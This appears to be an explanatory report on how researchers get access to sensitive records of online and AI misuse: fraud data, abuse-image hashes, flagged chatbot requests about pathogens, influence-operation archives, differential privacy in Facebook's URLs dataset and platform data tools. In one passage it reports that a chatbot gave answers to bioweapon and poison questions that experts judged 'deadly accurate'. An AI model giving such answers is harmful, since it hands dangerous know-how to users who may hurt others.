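# Research access to sensitive data on real-world misuse

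## What misuse data is, who holds it and why it is restricted

Misuse data are records of people using an online service or an AI model to cause harm. Examples include scam adverts, images of child sexual abuse, conversations in which someone asks a chatbot about a pathogen, and the activity of fake account networks. Researchers want these records to measure how common a harm is, build and test tools that detect it, and check what companies and governments claim about it. Most of the records are not public. The data holder, meaning the platform, police force, bank or AI company that has them, controls who may see them and usually has both legal and self-interested reasons to refuse.

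The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the *Data landscape review report 2024 to 2025* (2026), which sorts these obstacles into five groups: commercial, legal, ethical and cultural, data availability, and data quality. The review found little improvement since early 2023. It covers firms that build online-safety tools, not academics, and draws on 13 interviews, nine survey responses and about 55 reports, so it is a better guide to what the obstacles are than to how often each one stops a project.

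### Four kinds of record

In a typical online fraud, a bank customer might send £1,800 to a stranger for a motorbike advertised on a social network, receive nothing, and report the payment as a scam. The customer's bank then has a record of the amount, the time, both account numbers and the customer's description of what happened. The bank that received the money knows who opened the other account. The platform has the advert, the advertiser's account and the messages between the two people, and the police may have a crime report. Each holder has only part of the evidence, so a researcher who wants to follow the fraud from advert to loss needs at least two of them to cooperate. The platform's part alone can be enormous. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it removed over 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone had reported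 them. That figure doesn't show how many people paid, because the payments are in the banks' records.

Data protection law restricts the payment record because it identifies the sender and the recipient, and the recipient may be innocent. Investigations also need confidentiality, because an account holder who learns that a bank or the police are watching can empty the account. Banks have a commercial reason to keep their rules for stopping suspicious payments secret, since the rules would be useful to competitors and fraudsters. Contracts also make it harder to combine data from different sources. Some firms in the DSIT review already had lawful access to data from several platforms, each for a specific purpose, but still could not pool them.

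With seized images of child abuse, the record itself is illegal. When British police copy such an image from a suspect's laptop, they can add it to the Child Abuse Image Database, a secure national store of images, videos and their technical information, but criminal law prevents them from giving researchers a copy. *The Data Airlock* (Rolan, Dalins and Wilson, 2022) describes the restriction in Australia, which covers any "material that depicts or describes activity relating to child sexual abuse". Other reasons for restricting access would remain even if the law changed. Each new viewer adds to the harm done to the child in the picture, and the image may be evidence in an open case. Repeated exposure also causes secondary trauma in the police officers, forensic staff and developers who have to work with such material, and researchers would run the same risk. The paper also notes that the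 methods used to anonymise tables of numbers may not be practical for images, text, audio or video.

Companies also hold these images when users upload them. AI companies report what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that reviews such reports and passes them to the police. According to OpenAI, a report may contain information about the user and the child as well as the illegal content. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The company may file several reports about one user or one image, so the figure is not a count of offenders.

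The third kind of record is a flagged chat. In May 2026 an automated filter at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, blocked a request for help with writing a grant application for gain-of-function research on a virus (research that alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property). *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff looked further because the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, yet the work was to take place at a military research institute. It was impossible to tell from the text of the request whether this was misuse, since the same knowledge can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists it investigated meant any harm, and it withheld the names of their institutions and countries because identifying them could expose them to harm.

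Chats about pathogens are therefore restricted both for privacy and because of information hazard, the risk that arises from true information becoming known. If the model answered, the record contains the answer. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into questions that users put to the chatbot in the summer of 2025. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", so anyone who studied those logs would be reading instructions. OpenAI banned the users but, according to the Journal, did not inform the authorities. OpenAI states in *Our commitment to community safety* that it notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. A researcher who relied on police files would therefore miss conversations that did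 not meet that threshold. The operators of the platform behind the May request also used a zero-data-retention service, under which the provider does not store the content of conversations, so those chats left nothing to study.

The fourth kind of misuse data comes from influence operations. In August 2026 Meta announced that it had removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that it linked to Iran. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes operators who posed as American students, activists and graphic designers and posted political memes, some of them made with AI. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. Meta has the posts, the private messages the operators sent to politicians and news outlets, and the connection data, which showed that all their traffic passed through proxy and hosting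 services in the United States and Canada.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives the public a summary of each network: the number of accounts removed, their follower count, the country of origin, any advertising spending that Meta identified, and sometimes a sample image. One Russian network aimed at Hungary, for example, consisted of six accounts and four Pages with about 15,200 followers, and spent around $1,400 on adverts. The evidence given for its origin is one sentence reporting that the investigation found links to individuals in Russia. Meta also publishes some technical indicators, but outsiders cannot test the attribution without the underlying records.

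There are legitimate reasons to withhold the data. The followers and the recipients of messages are mostly real people with a right to privacy. Meta shared information about the Iranian operation with US law enforcement, which may want it kept confidential. Operators also adapt. A network run from France and Spain avoided Meta's rules on political advertising by buying patriotic adverts with no political content, then showing political posts to the audience it had gathered. A full account of how Meta recognised one network would help others avoid detection. But the same secrecy also protects the company from scrutiny. According to DSIT, many large platforms regard their data as a competitive asset and share them only where it suits their financial or regulatory interests. Outsiders cannot tell whether a platform is refusing access to protect an investigation or its own reputation.

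### Hashes and classifiers

Data holders find most misuse automatically, in one of two ways. The simpler way uses a hash, a short code computed from a file. The police, or an organisation working with them, compute the hash of a known abuse image and add it to a list. A platform then hashes every upload and checks the result against the list. A match identifies the image without anyone looking at it, and the list can go to companies that could never lawfully receive the pictures. In the Lantern programme, which an industry body called the Tech Coalition launched in late 2023, companies exchange such hashes along with usernames, email addresses and keywords linked to child abuse. The smallest change to a file produces a different exact hash, so many services use perceptual hashes, which give similar codes for resized or compressed copies. Differences between hashing methods still make it hard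 to combine different organisations' lists.

Hashes can only match material that somebody has already found. To detect new material, data holders need a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, here harmful and harmless. Developers train it on labelled examples, and it then gives each new item a score. The data holder flags items that score above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people. Two figures describe the result: recall, the share of all misuse that the classifier flags, and precision, the share of flagged items that are misuse.

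According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page, 12,614 (about 84%) of the 15,079 reports the company sent to NCMEC between January and June 2026 came from hash matching, and 2,018 came from a classifier for previously unknown material. The share of abuse images on the service that were already known could differ from 84%, because nobody can count the new images that the classifier missed.

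### Why researchers want real records

A laboratory can write a thousand fake scam messages or dangerous questions and test a classifier on them, but the result can be badly misleading when misuse is much rarer in real use. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In a test on 2,000 chats, half of them misuse, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 10. If an AI company used it on 10 million chats, of which 1 in 100,000 was misuse, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 100,000.

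| | Real traffic | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 10,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Cases of misuse | 100 | 1,000 |
| Misuse flagged | 90 | 900 |
| Harmless chats flagged | 99,999 | 10 |
| Precision | about 0.09% | about 99% |

Nothing about the classifier has changed between the two columns. Only the base rate has, meaning the share of misuse among all the chats. If *p* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, then

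precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. In real traffic, about 1,100 people come under suspicion for every true case. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flagged chat would need more than 3,300 hours to find the 90 cases.

Better recall would hardly help, because a classifier that caught all 100 cases would still have a precision of only 0.1%. Precision here depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, which would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 111,000 for half of the flagged chats to be real misuse. A small test cannot show that a classifier is this accurate. Even if it makes no mistakes on 1,000 harmless chats, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, which would mean 30,000 false alarms in the company's traffic. To rule out a rate worse than 1 in 111,000,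 the tester needs roughly 333,000 harmless chats without an error. Researchers therefore need ordinary records in bulk as well as examples of misuse, and this makes the privacy problem much larger, since nearly all of those records belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

A test set also needs harmless chats that are hard to classify, such as a virologist's question about transmission or a crime novelist's about poison. Including too few of these will make the false-alarm rate look lower than it is. Similarly, several developers told the DSIT reviewers that a useful image dataset has to include blurred, badly lit and low-resolution pictures, because these turn up in practice, and that artificial data can be "too perfect".

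Real records, however, include only the misuse that the data holder detected. In the example, the file contains 90 of the 100 cases, and the missing ten may well be the most skilful. The file also reflects the classifier's mistakes. In about a month of traffic to its chatbot, Meta found that nearly 92% of the prompts flagged for cyber misuse involved developing exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a security flaw, while only about 1% concerned ways of evading detection. Meta took this to mean that most of the people behind the prompts were still in the early stages of preparing attacks. That may be right, but security researchers write exploits too, and the percentages would look much the same if the classifier were better at recognising exploit code than anything else. Meta concedes that what it observes is "shaped by where and how we look". Settling the question would require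 a sample of the prompts that the classifier did not flag, which only Meta can draw.

Enforcement figures are also hard to interpret. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so roughly one appeal in ten succeeded. The share of all bans that were mistaken could be higher or lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and some people with a good case don't appeal either. An independent researcher could estimate that share by reviewing a random sample of bans, if the company allowed it.

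### The Five Safes

Government statisticians faced a milder version of this problem long before AI companies did, because tax returns, medical files and business surveys are both valuable for research and confidential. In early 2003 the board of the UK's Office for National Statistics considered a plan for a facility where academics could analyse such records under controlled conditions. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace the Five Safes to a document that accompanied this plan. The document divided the question of access into four parts: projects, people, settings and outputs. A few years later the statisticians added a fifth, the data themselves. National statistical offices in several countries have since adopted the framework, and according to *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) it is now applied to every form of statistical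 publication.

The most widely cited description, *Five Safes* by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, has one question for each part. The table lists these questions in rephrased form, each with a difficulty that misuse data bring.

| Part | Question | Difficulty with misuse data |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | The findings may embarrass the company that has to approve the study |
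| Safe people | Will the researchers use the data properly? | A dishonest researcher could misuse the content, as well as expose the people in it |
| Safe data | Could the data themselves reveal something confidential? | Removing names does not make an abuse image lawful or a weapon recipe harmless |
| Safe settings | Does the facility prevent unauthorised use? | The law may forbid the researcher even to look |
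| Safe outputs | Do the results give away anything confidential? | The result may be a trained model, from which an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the training data |

"Safe" here is a matter of degree. Desai and colleagues compare the five controls to the sliders on a graphic equaliser, which an engineer moves separately before judging the sound as a whole. Green and Ritchie illustrate this with three versions of one dataset. Anyone may download the open version, so all the protection has to come from removing detail. The licensed version keeps more detail, but users must apply for access and accept conditions. The version in a secure facility loses little beyond names and other direct identifiers, because trained researchers work on it in isolation and staff check every result before it leaves. Abuse images cannot be made safer by removing detail, so all the protection has to come from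 the other four controls.

Critics have called the Five Safes framework a box-ticking exercise. Green and Ritchie blame how organisations apply it, though they agree that it can become one and cite a British government body that declared itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they consider meaningless. Ritchie has an interest in the matter as a co-author of both this reply and the paper by Desai and colleagues. Their reply is fair as far as it goes, since the framework lists what to consider and leaves the decision to whoever runs the data. For misuse data, that is also its main weakness, because a platform may have a great deal to lose from a study of its own scam adverts, while a statistical office seldom has much to lose from a study of tax returns. Desai and colleagues ask what should happen when a project's results reflect badly on the data owner, but the framework has no rule for it.

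Three arrangements recur in attempts to open such records. A secure enclave is a controlled computing environment in which researchers can analyse data but cannot copy it out. One example is the UK Data Service's Secure Lab, which admits only approved researchers. Vetting is a check, by the data holder or a public authority, on who the researchers are and what they intend to do. In a data trust, independent trustees control access and have duties to the people the data concern.

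Labels like these reveal little about how an arrangement works in practice. Two enclaves with identical software can differ greatly if a regulator admits researchers to one and the company under study admits them to the other. The first thing to establish is therefore who decides on access. The second is who may apply, since a scheme open only to universities in one country excludes most journalists and charities. The third is whether researchers see the raw records, a sample, a summary, or only the output of their own code. It also matters what they may take away and who checks it, and who can end the arrangement and whether they can do so during a study. The last thing to establish is what research the arrangement has produced. Desai and colleagues observe that public bodies rarely consider what society loses when a valid project does not go ahead. Published studies are a crude measure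 of that loss, but outsiders can count them.

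## Facebook's data for academics: noise, errors and company control

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's personality quiz. The scandal gave Facebook, since renamed Meta, a reason to distrust academics who wanted its data, but also a reason to show that independent researchers could examine its effects on elections. That year the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily set up Social Science One as an intermediary between the company and researchers. Facebook promised that Social Science One would choose who got access and that researchers could publish their findings without the company's approval. King and Persily report in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that Facebook kept both promises.

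King and Persily had expected to release the data after about two months of work, but it took twenty. Facebook's lawyers sometimes argued that EU data protection law and a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission prevented researchers from analysing records about individuals, even with the names removed. King and Persily disagreed, though they conceded that it was Facebook that had paid a five-billion-dollar fine after Cambridge Analytica. They had thought that grouping the data by web link, vetting the researchers and monitoring their analyses would be enough to protect privacy. Facebook also wanted to add random noise to the numbers, and after more than a year of negotiation King and Persily accepted what they call "a technological solution to a political problem".

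Facebook (2020) announced the result in February 2020 and listed misinformation and manipulation among the subjects it would help researchers to study. The URLs dataset covered 38 million web links that people had shared on Facebook since January 2017, just after the 2016 US election that had caused much of the concern. One table gives each link's address, its title, any rating by fact-checkers, and the number of users who reported it as spam, false news or hate speech. The other counts how many people viewed, clicked, shared or reacted to the link, by country, month, age group and gender. It also divides US users by political leaning, which Facebook estimated from the pages they followed. Meta's *Private environment data tables*, which lists the columns, suggests that the number of people who shared a link without opening it might help to identify organised campaigns.

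No row in the tables describes a single person, and researchers could work with the data only on Facebook's servers. *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* (Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner, 2021) also had to go through a privacy check by Facebook, which asked for no changes. A journal that wants to verify a result has to apply for access itself. According to Meta's *URL Shares FAQ*, users may not scrape the links, so researchers studying fraud cannot use a program to collect the pages behind thousands of suspicious addresses.

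### Differential privacy

If Facebook published exactly how many women aged 25 to 34 in Italy viewed a certain link in March 2019, someone who already knew the count for all but one of them could subtract it and learn whether the last woman had viewed the link. Differential privacy prevents this by limiting how much a published result can reveal about any one person.

The dataset counts each user at most once per cell (one combination of link, country, month and group), so adding or removing one person changes the cell's count by at most one. Facebook then adds a random number, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, to the count and publishes the sum. If this noise is usually much larger than one, the published figure is almost equally likely whether or not a particular person viewed the link, so that person can plausibly deny having viewed it.

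The privacy budget, written ε, measures how close to equal these likelihoods are. Take two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's records. A method of publication *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ,

where δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails. A smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise. It is called a budget because every further statistic from the same records uses up some of it. Publishing two statistics that each have a budget of 0.3 can, at worst, cost 0.6. For this reason Meta turned down many researchers who asked for simple summaries of the original data, such as the range of each variable.

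Each view changes a count by only one, but a single user's views are spread across many counts, so the noise must be large enough to hide their combined effect. *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (2022), a study that Meta funded, takes its figures from the dataset's codebook. A user more active than 99% of the others contributed 51,914 views. Removing this user would lower 51,914 counts by one each, and for bell-curve noise the combined effect is the square root of that number, about 228. Facebook gave the noise on every count of views a standard deviation of 2,228, nearly ten times as much. This gives an ε of 0.349, with δ at 1 in 100,000. Since e^0.349 is about 1.42, the user's presence can make any published result at most 42% more likely, apart from the allowance δ.

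Facebook's privacy guarantee formally covers a single action, such as viewing one link. It extends to everything a person did only if they took few enough actions, so the most active 1% of users have weaker protection. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) calls this a "principled compromise" that is better than withholding the data, but urges companies to work towards protecting all of each user's actions.

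Suppose 2,000 people in Italy see a link to a fake investment site in one month, and 40 of them click it. The dataset splits the Italian views for that month into 21 cells, one for each combination of seven age groups (including "unknown") and three genders. To get the national total, a researcher adds 21 noisy counts. The noise in each count is independent, so the standard deviation of the total is 2,228 × √21, or about 10,200. The table compares the scam with a news story that three million people saw.

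| | Scam link | Viral story |
|---|---|---|
| True views | 2,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 10,200 | 10,200 |
| Where 95% of published totals would fall | −18,000 to 22,000 | 2,980,000 to 3,020,000 |
| Noise relative to true views | about 510% | about 0.3% |

The noise hardly matters for the viral story, but the scam's published view total would be negative about 42% of the time, and nobody could tell it from a link that no one had seen. Clicks need less noise than views because people click on far fewer links than they see, but even a standard deviation of 10 in each cell would give the total a standard deviation of 46, more than the scam's 40 real clicks. The noise is worse in the United States, where dividing the data by political leaning produces 126 cells a month and raises the standard deviation for total views to about 25,000.

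A researcher who already had a list of scam links could add up their view counts. The total number of views grows in proportion to the number of links, while the noise grows only with the square root of the number of links. With links like this one, the researcher would need about 100 to show that the total was above zero and about 10,000 to measure it to within 10%. Even then, the data would not show which links had reached the most people.

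The same thing happens in real studies. Bailey and colleagues could say only that 130 links from livebr0adcast.com that Facebook's fact-checking partners had rated as false or misleading had between 556,000 and 2 million US views. For Fox News, the range was 22.2 to 22.3 billion. Evans and King, in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, provide methods to correct the biases that noise introduces into averages and regressions. These methods make conclusions about large groups more reliable, but they cannot recover the true count for one small scam.

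### Links that never reached the dataset

Most scam links would not have been in the dataset, because Facebook included only links that users had shared publicly about 100 times or more. This threshold was meant to leave out private links, such as one to a family photo album. *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) tested the threshold's effect by comparing the dataset with records from the market research company Nielsen, which logs every page that a representative panel of Americans visits on their computers.

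In the URLs dataset, 10% of US clicks in December 2018 went to sites on a list of fake news publishers, compared with 2.5% in the Nielsen data. Allen and colleagues then searched Facebook's dataset for 1,000 links that the Nielsen panel had opened from Facebook. They found 84% of the fake news links, but only 50% of the other news links and 23% of the rest. The Nielsen panel did not cover phones, which might explain part of the difference. But when the researchers kept only the Nielsen links that also appeared in Facebook's data, the share of fake news rose from 2.5% to 7%, so most of the gap seems to come from the threshold.

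The bias makes fake news look more common and hides misuse that spreads through adverts. Publishers of fake news want people to share their stories publicly, but an advertiser who pays Facebook to show a link to selected users doesn't need anyone to share it. Allen and colleagues warn that the dataset poorly represents content spread through adverts, including disinformation. Scam adverts spread in the same way. The researchers suggested that Facebook could publish only the domain name for rarely shared links, which would hide the address of the photo album but still allow a count of visits to the site.

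Research on the dataset has therefore concentrated on popular news. Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, restricted their news sample to 1,231 heavily viewed domains, partly because the noise would have obscured the figures for smaller ones. They found that the gap between the news liberals and conservatives read widened in 2018 and again in 2020, around the time of two changes to how Facebook ranked posts, and that the quality of the news fell. *Cracking Open the EU Newsfeed* (2023) used the same data to compare credible and less credible news sources in France, Germany, Italy and the United States. These results are useful for understanding what large groups of people read, but provide little information about who was deceiving them.

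### The missing half of US users

In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, compared the dataset with figures that Facebook had published about the most popular content on its platform. Feinberg reports in the Independent that this comparison revealed that the data covered only about half of Facebook's US users. According to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021), researchers had been using the data for two years by then. Facebook had left out everyone who had not engaged with political pages enough for it to estimate their political leaning.

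How much the missing data mattered depended on the research question. Guess, Aslett and colleagues (2021) repeated their analysis of news on Facebook, *Cracking Open the News Feed*, with the full data and published a correction. The faulty data had contained 77.3% of all shares and 59.1% of all views. It had kept 59.4% of views of credible news and 56.7% of views of non-credible news, so the ratio of credible to non-credible views was only about 5% too high. But an estimate of how many times Americans had seen non-credible news would have been more than 40% too low.

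Bailey and colleagues found that older and more conservative users were more likely to see potential misinformation. They put a notice on the first page of their paper saying that the results describe only the half of US users who had a political score, and that the way these people use Facebook may have affected the findings. Leaving out the other half is a harder problem than leaving out a random half would have been, because people who ignore political pages may well differ from those who follow them in how much misinformation they see.

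The researchers had little chance of finding the fault. Noise made the data safer to share but did not help anyone check whether they were complete. The researchers had no raw records to compare with the tables, and the ban on copying prevented them from keeping old versions. Bailey and colleagues noticed that the data they analysed in May 2021 contained more records than the public description, but could not tell exactly what had changed. Giglietto found the fault because Facebook happened to have published other figures that should have matched the dataset but didn't.

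### The 2020 election studies

For the US presidential election of 2020, Meta went further and let academics help design experiments on its users. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a group of 17 outside researchers, who agreed on the questions and methods with Meta's staff. According to *The 2020 election on Facebook*, an account from CITAP, the University of North Carolina research centre where one of the 17 worked, Meta employees ran the analyses on the raw user data, and the academics' own access was limited.

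The experiments changed the feeds of randomly chosen participants and compared these participants with others whose feeds stayed the same. One group saw posts in chronological order instead of Facebook's usual ranking. Another saw no reshared posts, and a third saw fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. Unlike the URLs dataset, this design can show cause and effect, because the groups differ only by chance and by the change the researchers made.

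The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. The changes to the feed did not reduce political polarisation, and people who saw no reshared posts ended up knowing less about politics. A later paper from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, describes an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, in which a randomly chosen part of each group saw no political adverts for six weeks before the election. Removing the adverts had no detectable effect on polarisation, turnout or political knowledge. The studies measured how content affected ordinary users, so they are more useful for understanding the possible influence of manipulation than for understanding the accounts behind it.

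Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stresses that the company did not pay the outside researchers and that they had full independence. The project's observer, University of Wisconsin-Madison professor Michael Wagner, followed the work throughout and published a separate assessment. He judged the studies rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, but argued that they should not be a model for future collaborations because the researchers had "independence by permission from Meta", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

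The academics had the final say over the conclusions, but Wagner objected that Meta held all the data and gave them only certain kinds, as *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say* reports. The company could also influence the order of the work. In *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner recalls that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no large effects and pushed to have those papers finished first. A company that wanted to avoid new regulation would benefit if the first headlines reported that its feed had done little harm. Even if each paper was accurate, the order in which they came out could mislead the public.

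In 2024, attention also turned to whether Facebook's emergency measures around the election had skewed one of the experiments. These "break the glass" measures were meant to slow the spread of false and inflammatory posts. *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) summarises a critique by Bagchi and colleagues, who counted 63 such measures and estimated that they cut views of misinformation by at least 24%. Facebook had withdrawn them by March 2021. The experiment had found that people with a time-ordered feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources than people with the ranked feed. If the measures were improving the ranked feed at the time, that comparison would make Facebook's algorithm look better than it was in an ordinary month.

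The difference between the two groups is still a sound estimate for the period studied, because Facebook assigned people to the two feeds at random and both groups used the platform at the same time. The critique is about applying that estimate to other periods. Fraxanet and colleagues point out that platforms rarely disclose such changes in full, even to academics working with them on a study registered in advance.

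The URLs dataset, though noisy, provides some independent support for the critics' view that late 2020 was not a normal time on Facebook. Giglietto and Marino used a later version, which ran to October 2022, to study 130,448 widely shared links. They found that links with strongly partisan audiences received fewer views for a given number of shares. During the emergency measures, this penalty doubled and the advantage of sources with high journalistic standards grew sharply. An election also changes what people read, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the measures caused these changes. But the structure of people's friendship networks can't easily explain such rapid swings, because it changes slowly.

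### From CrowdTangle to the Meta Content Library

Journalists and many academics relied on CrowdTangle, a simpler tool owned by Facebook that let them search public posts by pages, groups and prominent accounts and see how many people had reacted to each. The counts had no added noise, so a reporter could follow one suspicious page from day to day. But CrowdTangle also had gaps and, as with the URLs dataset, outsiders noticed the problem. NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Thousands of Jan. 6 posts disappear from Facebook's transparency tool* describes how a university team found that posts from around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 were missing, including some that incited violence.

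Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, covers public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Researchers apply to a data archive at the University of Michigan, not to Meta. Bellingcat's *Meta Content Library*, a guide for investigators last updated in July 2025, puts the usual wait at two to four weeks, or three to six months if several institutions are involved or the application needs further review. The Library is open to academics and non-profit researchers, but not to reporters at commercial newspapers, who could use CrowdTangle.

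Approved researchers can search the Library through a website or write programs that query it from inside a secure enclave. In a letter to a US senator, Meta lists more than 100 searchable data fields, along with common analysis software and notebooks that a team can share. The Library includes comments, which scammers and coordinated networks often use to reply to other people's posts. As of March 2026, it contained posts to Facebook pages, groups and events, and posts on personal profiles that were verified or had at least 100 followers. Researchers could see what a new fake profile with 60 followers posted in a public group, but not what it posted on its own profile. The Library does not include private messages or the connection data that Meta uses to link accounts to each other.

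Meta's *Search quality* reports that the Library's search had a median precision of 99% for Facebook posts in the first days of December 2024, which means that nearly everything it returned matched the query. A study of misuse also needs high recall, meaning that the search finds most of the posts that match, and Meta acknowledges that some results are incomplete. Meta checked whether the returned posts were representative of the full set. A representative sample is enough for a study of average behaviour, but a researcher tracing a network of twenty accounts needs the posts those accounts made, and such a sample could easily omit most of them.

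These tests also cannot reveal posts that were never in the Library. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (2026) checked for missing posts by starting from what users see. Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give researchers access to public data. The auditors set up two accounts that posed as ordinary users, recorded everything in their feeds during two election periods, and then looked for the same posts in the Meta Content Library and TikTok's equivalent. They found that posts were systematically missing, and traced the losses to three kinds of restriction imposed by the platforms. Two accounts are too few to estimate how much is missing overall. But because the losses followed from the platforms' own rules, they are not random, and researchers cannot correct for them by collecting more posts.

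Meta's *Disclosures and disclaimers* gives no warranty that the data are accurate or complete. It also warns that the company may be unable to fix faults in older data, because the retention period for the original records may have ended.

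## Influence operations: Twitter's archive and the EU's fine on X

When a platform removes an influence operation, the fake accounts disappear along with everything they posted, and outsiders usually get only the company's summary. In October 2018 Twitter, since renamed X, began publishing the posts themselves. Its first release, which anyone could download, covered 3,841 accounts that Twitter linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had run fake American profiles around the 2016 US election, and 770 accounts that appeared to come from Iran. The accounts had posted more than 10 million tweets and over 2 million images, videos and broadcasts, some as early as 2009.

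Each release contained a table of accounts, a table of tweets and the attached media. The account table listed each account's profile text, stated location, creation date and follower count. The tweet table listed each tweet's text, time, hashtags, links, and counts of likes and retweets. Twitter left out tweets that the operators had deleted.

Publishing this data risked exposing innocent people, because an operator might have hijacked a real person's account or Twitter might have made a mistake. Twitter therefore replaced the username, display name and account number with a hash for accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers. Each account kept the same hash throughout a release, so researchers could follow it over the years and see which accounts retweeted each other, but they could not look up its username on Facebook or in old news reports. Researchers who needed the original names could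 apply to Twitter for an unhashed copy.

Twitter attributed networks by combining the accounts' public behaviour with technical records that only it held. In August 2019 it published 936 accounts that had tried to discredit the protests in Hong Kong, and blamed the Chinese state. China blocks Twitter, and many of the operators hid their location with virtual private networks, but some connected from mainland IP addresses that the authorities had left unblocked. Twitter did not publish these addresses, so outsiders could check that the accounts behaved alike but had to rely on the company to say who ran them. Twitter at first wrongly blamed Russia for 228 accounts in a January 2019 release, then decided that they belonged to a Venezuelan operation.

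Because the archive covered many countries in the same format, researchers could look for behavior that different operations shared. For *Coordination Patterns Reveal Online Political Astroturfing Across the World*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) searched all the campaigns in the archive for accounts that posted or retweeted the same message at almost the same time. On average, 74% of the accounts in a campaign did this, while ordinary users hardly ever did. Eady and colleagues (2023) used Twitter's list of Russian accounts to find out who had seen those accounts' posts in 2016. Among nearly 1,500 Americans who had answered surveys and shared their Twitter usernames, 1% accounted for 70% of the exposure. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or votes.

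### Only the operations that Twitter caught

The archive's main flaw was that it held only what Twitter had caught and chosen to publish, a flaw shared by all records of detected misuse. If Twitter found networks partly by looking for accounts that posted in unison, the 74% figure is too high for influence operations in general, and a detector trained on the archive may miss other kinds of operation. The study of 2016 likewise could not count exposure to Russian accounts that Twitter never identified.

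Twitter also decided how much of each network to release. In June 2020 it published 23,750 accounts at the core of a Chinese operation, but not the roughly 150,000 that had amplified them. Six months earlier it had published 5,929 accounts from a Saudi network of more than 88,000 and withheld the rest, partly to protect people whose accounts the operators might have taken over. That was a good reason, but the omissions meant that nobody outside the company could reconstruct how either network spread its messages.

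By December 2021 Twitter had released 37 datasets from 17 countries, containing more than 200 million tweets. It then ended the public releases and announced the Moderation Research Consortium, a group of vetted academics, journalists and civil society researchers who would receive data privately. Vetting allowed Twitter to share more sensitive material, and the company also planned to cover harms other than state-linked operations. But vetting also meant that a reader who doubted a finding could no longer download the data to check it.

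The consortium opened for applications in September 2022. Elon Musk bought Twitter the next month and soon laid off about half its staff. By January 2023 the consortium had stalled. No law required Twitter to run the archive or the consortium, so a new owner could abandon either without giving a reason.

### The end of free access

Researchers could still collect tweets through Twitter's API, an interface that lets a program request data from a service. They needed it even for work on the archive, because they had to compare fake accounts with ordinary ones. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined X, reports that thousands of academics could collect up to 10 million tweets a month for free until the spring of 2023. Twitter then closed the academic programme and told researchers to use its commercial plans.

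| Plan | Price per month | Posts a researcher could collect per month |
|---|---|---|
| Academic (until spring 2023) | Free | 10 million |
| Free | Free | None |
| Basic | $100 | 10,000 |
| Pro | $5,000 | 1 million |
| Enterprise | From $42,000 | By agreement |

Collecting a month's allowance under the old programme would have taken ten months and cost $50,000 at the Pro rate. A researcher gave the Commission survey data showing that more than a hundred projects, some of them EU-funded, stopped between April and November 2023. Projects that later regained access could not count on collecting the posts they had missed, because posts from fake accounts often disappear within weeks.

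### A legal right to public data

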